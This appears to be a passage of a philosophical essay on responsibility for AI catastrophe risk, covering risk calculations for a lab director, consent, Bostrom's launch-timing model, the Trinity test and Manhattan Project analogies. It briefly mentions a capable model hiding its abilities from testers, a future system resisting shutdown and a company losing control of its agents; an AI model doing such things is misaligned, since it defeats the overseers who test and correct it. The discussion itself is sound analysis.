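Littlejohn makes a related point about advice in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*. If an adviser who knows which drug is the cure tells Jill she ought to give drug A, the adviser seems to be disagreeing with her, not using "ought" in another sense.

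Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends a prospective view but accepts that people use "ought" and "right" for several purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say that the other drug would have been right, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient wants doctors to be rational, so he may say that she was right to give the safe drug. Mason judges an action by what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, including about the probabilities. This seems the best standard for judging developers, since they can't lower it by failing to think or by thinking wishfully.

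### When a reasonable choice ends in disaster

Suppose Jill gives John drug B and he dies of an allergy that no test could have detected. On the prospective view she did the right thing and so has a justification, while on the objective view she did the wrong thing but has an excuse, because she could not have known. On the subjective view she did the right thing because she believed drug B was best, and this would be true even if she had believed it for a silly reason. Whichever view is correct, John's family has no grounds to blame her.

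The disagreement is sharper when someone takes a foolish risk and nothing happens. Mason imagines driving home late at night and speeding through a junction to send an email that could save a lot of people money. There is a small chance of a fatal crash, but no other car is coming. On the objective view, it was right to speed through, though a defender of that view can still blame the driver for taking the chance.

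Parfit thinks that both kinds of rightness make sense, but that blame should depend on what a person had reason to believe. Some utilitarians have said that Hitler's parents did something objectively wrong when they had him. This sounds absurd only if we take it as blame, because they could not have known what he would do. Zimmerman makes blame depend on what the person believed, even if the evidence pointed the other way, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty*. On his view, a developer who sincerely dismisses clear evidence of danger does wrong, but she is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance, and Zimmerman thinks people rarely are.

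Therefore, even if an inquiry after a catastrophe correctly concludes that the director should never have built her system, it has not yet shown that she is to blame. It would also have to establish what she could reasonably have believed when she decided to build it.

Another difficulty for the objective view is that the effects of an act continue long after anyone can trace them. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and so saves an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even small acts can change who meets whom and which children are born. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, states the objection as the claim that we have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be. If so, neither the director nor anyone who blames her can be sure which choice would be better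 in the very long run.

Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these distant effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, so they cancel out when we calculate expected value. The prospective view therefore still works in simple cases, but she thought the problem remains when we have specific reasons to expect opposite effects. A minor AI accident, for example, might frighten governments into sensible regulation or into a military race. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone choosing a policy by its long-run effects, but it is a poor defence for exposing people to a risk of death, because their claim not to be killed doesn't depend on the distant future.

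### The director's calculation

We can now apply the prospective view to the director, assuming for the moment that her figures are reasonable. Building carries a 6% risk of catastrophe. The risk of holding back combines the 30% chance of a pause with the 70% chance that the rival launches:

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 0.6% + 7% = 7.6%

Building reduces the risk by 1.6 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that is 1.6 million fewer expected deaths. If nothing else mattered, she ought to build.

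This verdict depends on figures that nobody can measure precisely. She ought to hold back if the risk from her own system is more than 7.6%, or if the risk from the rival's is less than about 7.7%. Smaller errors in both estimates can also reverse the verdict. Suppose she is wrong by one percentage point about each system, and hers really carries a 7% risk and the rival's 9%. Holding back then carries a risk of 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 9% = 6.9%, which is slightly lower than the 7% risk of building.

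Both mistakes are also likely to favour building, since her staff and investors want her to build and she has probably spent years telling people that her laboratory is the careful one. Besides getting a second opinion, she could refuse to build unless the advantage was much larger than 1.6 points. If several laboratories reason as she does, the one that most underestimates its own danger may well build first. She might also wait and test her system for longer, and Nick Bostrom has modelled the best time to launch.

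But suppose she is right about everything. If she holds back, the total risk is 7.6%, with 7 points coming from the rival's launch and 0.6 from the danger that remains if there is a pause. If she builds, the risk is 6%, all of it from her own system. Building lowers the total risk, but it replaces a danger that was mostly someone else's doing with one that is entirely hers, and the people in danger have not agreed to it.

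### When other people bear the risk

Jill can ask John whether he wants to take a chance on drug A. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

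Requiring consent, as doctors do before an operation, seems natural, but Häggström reports a 2006 objection by the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, one person can stop any project that affects the public, and if people have no veto, they can't opt out, so it is misleading to say that they have given informed consent. Häggström would prefer a collective decision, made through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be far better than leaving the decision to a company, though voters in one country can't consent for people in another. A collective decision would not help the director if the rival was about to launch. Holding back would also leave people exposed to a risk they had not accepted.

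Another possibility is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, whether or not anyone can ask their permission. If this right has no exceptions, nobody may drive, because every journey carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. Zimmerman avoids this result by limiting the right. Roughly, he thinks other people must not put us at risk by failing to do what is best on their evidence. On this view, a careful driver with a good reason for her journey violates nobody's rights, even if she hits someone.

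That limit makes the right less useful, because we have to know which risks are acceptable before we can tell whether anyone has violated it. Littlejohn also points out that if people have rights only against risk, and not against harm itself, someone who injures another person after a reasonable choice apparently owes them no compensation. Adams's view, that people who take a risk are also responsible for the harm it leads to, is easier to accept.

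Contractualists ask whether we could justify a risk to each person separately. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one somebody could reasonably reject. We compare people's complaints one at a time, so small conveniences for millions of people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

The verdict then depends on whether we compare the complaints before or after the outcome is known. An ex post contractualist considers how people actually end up. Occasionally an aeroplane crashes into a house, and the person it kills has a far stronger complaint than a passenger who would otherwise have had to take the train. This seems to rule out both flying and driving. An ex ante contractualist considers each person's prospects beforehand. The person in the house had only a tiny chance of being hit, and probably gains something from living in a world with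 aeroplanes.

Lenman, in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), and Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defended versions of the ex ante approach. Lenman gave weight to whether the person imposing the risk had taken reasonable precautions, so that she could justify herself even to someone she ended up harming. Frick imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed. About 1,000 children would die if all of them had the riskier vaccine, but a parent could reasonably choose it for their own child.

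The main objection to the ex ante approach is that it seems to allow too much. Before the draw, a lottery that picked a few people for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's chances of survival. Frick answered that we must be able to justify each stage of a plan to each person when it is carried out. Once the lottery has picked its victims, nobody could justify the experiments to them.

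On the director's figures, building improves everyone's prospects, so she passes the ex ante test, but only because the rival is likely to launch if she doesn't build. Most people would have been safer still if neither laboratory had launched, and they could reasonably ask what she did to bring that about. If she never seriously tried to arrange a pause, saying that one was unlikely is a weak answer.

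Hansson proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thought that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers accept some danger from one another, and all of them get to use the roads. A factory that pollutes one village and sends its profits elsewhere does not offer the villagers a fair exchange.

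Hansson's test explains why driving is acceptable better than comparing total deaths does. But it is hard to decide what counts as part of the exchange. An AI company can promise that its product will eventually benefit everyone, including people who may never see any of the benefits. Very few people could impose a comparable danger on the company in return. The test also seems too strict in emergencies, because it may be right to divert a flood from a city onto a few farms even if the farmers gain nothing.

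The precautionary principle concerns what to do before anyone has proved that a danger is real. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. Stronger versions forbid anyone to start a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. Häggström similarly argues that AI developers should have to show that the risk from a model is small before they release it.

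Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. The director faces this problem, since a catastrophe may happen whether she builds or not. The objection is less persuasive when a government is deciding whether to let either laboratory launch, because the government could stop both, and on her figures a pause would reduce the risk to 2%.

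### The Trinity test

People have faced a choice of this kind before. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned.

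At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to work on whether the atmosphere could be set on fire. According to a first-hand recollection in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, Konopinski showed that this was "incredibly impossible". The main reason is that the burning air would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could produce it. According to the same recollection, Enrico Fermi invited his colleagues at the test to bet on whether the atmosphere would ignite, but only to relieve the tension.

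Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the story differently. He wrote that physicists did the reassuring calculations only after the test, and that by one account Fermi had put the chance as high as 10%. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin did not write their report until 1946, which may explain some of the confusion about dates.

We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so on the objective view this danger was no reason to cancel the test. On the prospective view, the people in charge needed very good evidence of that beforehand. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, can imagine accepting the decision to go ahead, but only because he regards the evidence as overwhelming.

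It is harder to say how much doubt would have been too much. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A calculation can also be wrong. A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake in Konopinski's work would have been a much bigger worry than three in a million, even though most mistakes would not have changed his conclusion. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

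Häggström compares the Trinity nuclear test with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The physicists' report concluded that the test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's technical report concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed". Häggström finds the two passages eerily similar, and notes that in both cases the people in charge went ahead anyway.

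The similar wording proves little. Scientists often end a report by asking for more research, and the physicists wrote theirs after the test, so their report is poor evidence of how doubtful they were beforehand. In both decisions, though, a small group accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else without asking them.

OpenAI had weaker evidence than the physicists did. The physicists were worried about one specific mechanism and could study it with well-tested theories. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an advanced AI system will do. Companies test their models instead, but Häggström points out that testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might hide its abilities. Testing also exposes the company's own staff to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

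Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development leads to human extinction, because AI might also save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. If 35 models each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. It is not very reassuring that no model has caused a catastrophe so far, because a model with a 2% risk of causing one usually wouldn't.

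GPT-4 was easier to justify than the Trinity test in another respect. OpenAI controlled access to the model and could have restricted or withdrawn it if something went wrong, but nobody could have put out the atmosphere if the test had ignited it. Häggström's comparison therefore fits GPT-4 much less well than it fits a future system that could resist being shut down.

Some people want AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as Konopinski did. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Häggström judges the current risk of extinction to be well into double-digit percentages, but he has declined to calculate it. He thinks that a world with superintelligent AI is too unfamiliar for a reliable mathematical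 model, and that an unreliable calculation would only make a guess look more precise than it is.

If Häggström is right, the director's 6% and 7.6% are guesses too, and she can learn very little from the gap of 1.6 percentage points between them. A rule of avoiding the worst outcome might have helped Harry, but it doesn't help her, because the worst outcome of either choice is a catastrophe. But building would end any chance of a pause, and her own work would endanger people without their agreement. She ought to have held back unless people with nothing to gain agreed that the rival's system was clearly more dangerous than hers.

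## Delaying AI, and the harms of the delay

The director could also have held back and campaigned for a pause. If her campaign succeeds, both laboratories stop, the risk of catastrophe falls to 2%, and nobody builds an advanced system for several years. In those years people keep dying of cancer, heart disease and old age, and AI might have found treatments that would have saved some of them. The director doesn't want anyone to die, but she can foresee that some people may die because of a pause. Is she morally responsible for those deaths?

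The harm from delay could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that sound policy must weigh these deaths against those AI might cause. Opponents of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, sometimes compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the patient will eventually die of the disease without it.

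### Launching now or never

Bostrom's calculation includes only the interests of people alive today. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, in contrast to an impersonal one, which also includes people who will exist only if humanity survives. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

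If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of killing everyone, a launch would give people an average of 140 more years of life, more than three times the 40 they can expect now. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and a launch would increase life expectancy only if the risk was below about 33%. That limit rises to about 67% if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as it is now.

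### How long to wait

Delaying AI is like postponing an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk of launching AI by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at the present rate. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year is worthwhile for them only if it makes the launch safer by enough to offset that chance.

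Take a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, so the chance of a successful launch rises by 2 percentage points, from 80% to 82%. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and 2.5% of 80% is also 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only 8 months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points, while the chance of dying first takes away little more than 1 point, so people should wait longer. These are some of the delays that Bostrom calculates:

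| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only if the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If research is fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety improves little.

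Bostrom's formula also implies a level of risk at which people should stop waiting:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks (about 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year). With these values, people who followed the model would launch once the chance of killing everyone had fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%, because from then on they would lose more by waiting than they would gain.

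Bostrom adds several complications, which change the delays but seldom make them very long. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the 8-month delay grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also value an extra year less when they already expect a long life, the delay is 1.1 years.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause would help too, if the people in charge were willing to act on a bad result.

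### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a badly made pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Development might move to less careful companies and countries, or into military programmes with less oversight. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. A government might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce the pause, or the pause might become a permanent ban.

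He is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to pause for extra precautions, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it has a greater risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban with effective inspections might keep the work out of military programmes, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent.

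Someone who campaigns for a pause can foresee these dangers, so she should care about how the pause works as well as whether it happens. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and one could easily write an equally long list of ways that hurrying could go wrong. He says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### What changed since 2003

In 2003 Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that anyone who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible should care far more about existential risk (the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential) than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use up at most about 1% of the time available. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay that long.

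Bostrom changed his premise about whose lives count. His 2003 argument depended on vast numbers of people who do not exist yet, and his 2026 argument leaves them out. The reversal is only partial, because he had already pointed out in 2003 that someone who cared mainly about existing people would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger that those people would die of old age first. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, though he said it may be part of a more plausible view.

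Even a modest concern for future people greatly lengthens the delay. One participant in that discussion reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

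Bostrom replied to other critics that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. They do, but this shows only that people care less about future generations, while the case for a short delay requires that they hardly care at all. A parent who spends more on this year's holiday than on her unborn great-grandchildren may still be horrified by the thought that she will never have any.

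### Doubts about the numbers

Bostrom concedes that he chose the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that a figure of a million years would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, because the tolerable risk would rise to almost 100%. But in the timing model, people should still wait until the risk had fallen to about 19%, since m₁ is already close to zero.

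A lower figure matters much more. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, then under the same formula they should wait until the risk was about 6%, and the 8-month delay would become nearly 11 years. The case for hurrying is therefore much weaker for anyone who expects AI to cure some diseases but not ageing. It is also weaker if only rich people or rich countries get the treatments, or if medical research could extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would justify a longer delay.

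One of his footnotes allows x to stand for the share of humanity that is expected to die, which leads to a stranger result. Another commenter noticed that the simple model then treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan abhorrent, and the commenter argued that the launch is even worse, because the plan's survivors could at least have children.

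Bostrom answered that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that taking it would increase life expectancy under his assumptions. He added that killing a random selection of people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the same number die. Both replies are reasonable, but the second creates a problem for anyone who uses his model to argue against a pause. If it matters whether we kill people or let events take their course, it should also matter that a launch might kill healthy people, while a pause would let people die of illnesses they already have.

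### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to disown a reckless conclusion by saying that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. This is a little unfair, since philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't hold, and Bostrom states the restriction in his title. But readers can easily remember the surgery comparison and the phrase "swift to harbor" without the restriction, and Häggström worries about what politicians and AI executives will do with them.

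His better objection is that the model leaves out most of what people want. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this. Still, people care about their children and the survival of humanity, and many don't want to live for centuries.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When another critic made a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that working out the risks can help whoever has to decide. But an 85-year-old man with heart failure who would gladly accept a 20% risk from superintelligence can't take that risk without also imposing it on a healthy 6-year-old girl.

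Bostrom recognises this conflict. He expects people who are old, ill or poor to have more reason to want an early launch, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. People with little time left could also complain that nobody asked them about a pause. Their complaint deserves an answer, but it seems weaker than the girl's, because she objects to other people putting her life at risk, while they object to waiting for a treatment that nobody has invented.

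### Blame for deaths during a pause

We can roughly apply Bostrom's comparison to the director's pause. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the rival launches and 2% with the pause. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the pause prevents 8 million expected deaths. If AI would have prevented one in ten of the deaths that happen each year, each year of delay results in 6.2 million more deaths, and the pause does more harm than good after about 15 months. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the pause prevents 640 million expected deaths and could last about a century before doing more harm than good. These totals ignore people's ages and whether AI would save lives or only prolong them for a while, but they show that a campaigner needs some idea of how bad a catastrophe would be.

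Even if the director's pause lasted too long, she wouldn't necessarily be to blame for everyone who died during it. She would have good reason to use a low estimate of AI's benefits, since nobody knows which treatments it would have found, and Bostrom himself notes that new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. But she couldn't leave the benefits out entirely, because her case for a pause also rests on an uncertain danger. If she counts a 10% chance of catastrophe, she should also count a 10% chance of a cure.

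She might add that nobody can name anyone who died because of the pause. That will probably protect her from blame, but it doesn't make the deaths matter less. Nobody could have named the victims of a catastrophe in advance either, but she thought their lives were worth protecting.

Her best defence is that, on most views, she allowed these deaths rather than caused them. If causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, she needs a weaker reason to pause than the rival needs to launch a dangerous system. But because she set out to delay the technology, she must still be able to tell a dying patient why she thought the delay was worth it.

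### Slow drug approvals

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1960 the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

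If she had approved it, people would have blamed her for the injured children, but hardly anyone notices when a regulator delays a good drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find a single case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a new drug, though it had held countless hearings to criticise approvals. Officials who care about their careers will therefore tend to be too cautious, even if more patients die as a result.

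A simpler explanation for this pattern than regulators being less responsible for deaths they allow is that the victims of delay are harder to identify. A child injured by a drug can be identified, while a patient who dies waiting for one is recorded as having died of heart disease. AIDS was an exception. In October 1988 activists, some of them seriously ill, surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew what they were waiting for and could say that the delay was killing them, and people blamed the regulator.

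Regulators also have a duty to approve good drugs within a reasonable time, so they can be to blame for deaths they merely allow. An agency is to blame for the delay if it leaves an application unread for a year, but not if it spends the year on a necessary trial, even if the drug turns out to be safe and patients died in the meantime. A pause in AI development should be judged the same way. In Bostrom's model, a delay with no safety progress is useless unless the risk is so high that nobody should ever launch, so people who obtain a pause and don't use it to improve safety have much less of an excuse.

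The comparison with drugs fails in one respect that favours delay, which is who bears the risk. The AIDS activists were asking to risk their own lives, and a regulator can let a dying patient try an unapproved drug without endangering anyone else. Building superintelligence to save dying patients would put other people at risk too.

### Holding back a rescuer

So far the director has only declined to help, by delaying her own system. But a pause would also stop her rival, and that may be worse. If you held back a man who was swimming towards a drowning child, most people would think that you had killed her or done something nearly as bad, not merely let her drown. Forcing the rival to stop looks similar if the rival's system would have cured the sick.

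The swimmer, though, endangers only himself. The rival is more like a man racing a speedboat towards the child through a crowd of bathers. You may stop the boat if it is likely to kill several bathers, but not if it might only splash them. If the director's figures are right, the rival has a 10% chance of causing an enormous disaster, which seems a good enough reason to stop the rival, at least while someone looks for a safer route.

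Responsibility for blocking a rescue also depends on how close the rescuer was. The swimmer was about to reach the child, but nobody knows whether superintelligence will produce the treatments that Bostrom imagines, or when. Someone who blocked a vaccine that had passed its trials, only because AI had helped design it, would be much more like the person who holds back the swimmer. The director should therefore stop as little as possible. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that AI could bring ambitious benefits without the autonomy and generality associated with superintelligence. If that is right, a pause could leave medical software alone, and a campaigner who insisted on stopping it too would bear much more responsibility for patients it could have saved.

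### The delays of 2026

Some AI companies delayed their own work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

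It would be absurd to blame OpenAI for the roughly 2.4 million deaths that occur in any two weeks. A short pause at one company does not postpone every future cure by two weeks, and a company that has just lost control of its agents has a good reason to stop and find out why. Bostrom also worries least about pauses like these, in which each company held back its own work. OpenAI's condition for resuming resembles his suggestion that developers let evidence about safety determine how long they wait.

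On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the AI industry to coordinate its pace and perhaps gain an extra year or two. This broader slowdown could do more harm. Amodei had earlier insisted on pushing ahead in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI that ended with "We have no time to lose". Häggström found this appalling and feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go faster.

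Amodei can't easily say that the delay would do no harm, because in 2024 he predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. If he is right, waiting another year or two would mean that some people die of diseases that AI would soon have cured. Even so, a delay of that length could be in the interests of people alive today. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is 2.6 years if the risk is 20% and safety research halves it every year. If the risk is only 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is not to wait. Anyone who asks for the extra time should therefore be able to say what research it would allow and how much safer that research is likely to make the launch.

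## Averting a danger by means that may bring it about

If the director builds an AI system to prevent a catastrophe, the system could itself cause one. Scientists made a similar choice when they helped build the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build it first. A campaigner for a pause, by contrast, accepts one kind of harm to prevent another.

### The fear of a German bomb

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, wanted to warn the American government that Germany might use it to make a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, he and two other Hungarian refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Szilard probably drafted the letter. In the passages quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein called such bombs conceivable,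 though far from certain, and warned that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt replied in October that he had set up a board to investigate.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had separately worked out that uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb only so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes Rotblat as saying that he never imagined the Allies using it, even against Germany.

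Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory, in 1944. That March, he recalls in *Rotblat Account*, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Towards the end of the year, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its own project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

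Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that these groups together were a minority, and most scientists on the project were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb.

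### When the reason lapses

Einstein's letter and Rotblat's work at Los Alamos should be judged separately. Signing the letter was a single act, in August 1939, when Einstein had good reason to fear a German bomb. He later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. He couldn't have known that when he signed, so his remark is about what would have been best given all the facts, and it doesn't show that signing the letter was unjustified.

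Working on a bomb is different because a scientist chooses to continue every day. A good reason for going to the laboratory in 1943 may no longer apply in 1945. Similarly, a blizzard can justify breaking into a cabin, but it doesn't justify staying for the rest of the winter. What the person has already done remains justified, but continuing needs a reason that still holds.

The scientists who wanted to shorten the war with Japan had such a reason, but it was a new one. They had joined to stop Germany from using a bomb, and were now helping their own government use one. This might still have been right if it saved enough lives, but they could not justify it by their original fear. Curiosity and career prospects explain why people stayed, but don't justify staying. Waiting until after the test to debate the bomb's use also left very little time, since the first bomb fell on Japan three weeks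 later.

In practice, the reasons for doing dangerous work rarely stop applying on a particular day. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat says he could see from the start of his time at Los Alamos that the German threat didn't really justify his being there. He kept working because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. This was a sensible precaution for a while, but people who keep working until they are certain a rival has failed may never stop.

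Leaving also didn't undo Rotblat's contribution. The security service accused him of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. He disproved the charge but had to agree to say that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his departure could not persuade anyone else to leave. A person who has helped to create a danger may still have a duty to reduce it, like the man who woke to find he had set his mattress on fire. Rotblat spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Szilard, who stayed, petitioned President Truman in July 1945 to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. Saunders notes that the petition never reached Truman, and that Groves responded by looking for evidence of unlawful behaviour by Szilard.

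As Groves's remark at dinner also shows, the scientists could have considered at the start that a government that builds a weapon to deter one enemy will probably keep it when that enemy is gone. Their fear of Germany may well have been serious enough to justify accepting this, but they should have counted it as a likely result of their work.

### Careful people in the lead

Several AI laboratories began with a similar argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, founded Anthropic. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful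 AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

These founders seem to have feared the danger sincerely, but each laboratory they started added a strong competitor to the race. They can reply that a careful laboratory also influences the others. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 for matching its safeguards to the dangers of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. It is hard to say whether this benefit outweighs the added pressure to move quickly.

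Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, describes racing as doing something harmful because you think the world will be better off if you win than if someone else does. He thinks people who race should write down beforehand when they would stop. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. Saunders considered the clause mostly unrealistic, and saw few other serious attempts at an alternative to racing before he resigned.

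### Safety research that made a product

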